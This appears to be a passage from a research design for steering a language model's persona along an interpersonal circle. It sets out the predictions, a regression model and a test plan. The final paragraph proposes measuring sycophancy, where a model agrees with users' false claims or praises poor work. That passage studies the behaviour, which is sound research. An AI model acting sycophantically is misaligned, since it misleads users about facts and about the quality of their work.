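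An evaluative factor would be harder to recognise. Suppose people approve of the warm, gregarious, dominant and modest octants and disapprove of the other four. If steering toward any compliment raises the first four ratings by 1 and lowers the rest by 1, the changes have an angle of 22.5° and a fit of 0.85, which is good by the usual standard even though the model has only become more likeable. The wording and the 12 positions are therefore essential. The table shows what each picture predicts at 90°, without noise.

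| Arrangement of the traits | Angle after steering toward "assertive" | Angle after steering toward "bossy" | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 90° | 90° | 1.00 |
| Independent axes | 90° | 90° | 0.50 |
| Evaluative factor | 22.5° | 202.5° | 0.85 |

With an evaluative factor, the measured angle would stay at 22.5° for compliments and 202.5° for criticisms at all 12 positions, whereas on a circle it would rotate with the position the agent was steered to.

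The truth may be a mixture, so the researchers should also estimate how much each picture contributes. If φ is the steered angle and θ the rated one, they could fit

change = c + A cos(φ − θ) + B n(φ − θ) + C s₁s₂

The constant c is a general rise or fall in all the ratings. The function n is 1 for traits within 30° of each other, −1 for traits within 30° of being opposites and 0 for the rest. This allows near-synonyms to move together even if the axes are independent. The last term multiplies the desirability of the steered wording, s₁, by that of the rated octant, s₂. A large A would support the circle, a large B would support independent axes and a large C would support an evaluative factor.

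The 12 steered positions and eight octants form 96 combinations. In 48 of them, the position and octant are 45° to 75° or 105° to 135° apart. These 48 are the most useful for choosing between the circle and independent axes, because the circle predicts changes with a magnitude of 0.26 to 0.71, whereas independent axes predict none. If all three estimates are small, the traits probably overlap in more dimensions than any of these arrangements allows.

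In a further round, the researchers could steer the model with mixtures of only the warmth and dominance vectors. If a mixture aimed at 315° makes the model as modest as the modesty vector does, two controls are enough for that trait. The researchers should repeat the experiment on several models, because the same persona may differ between models.

The same experiment could also locate sycophancy on the circle. The researchers would add questions in which the user states something false or shows off poor work, then count how often the model agrees with the false claim or praises the poor work under each of the 12 neutral vectors. If a form of sycophancy has a position on the circle, its frequency should follow a cosine wave that peaks at that angle. Agreement and praise might peak at different angles, or one of them might show no wave.
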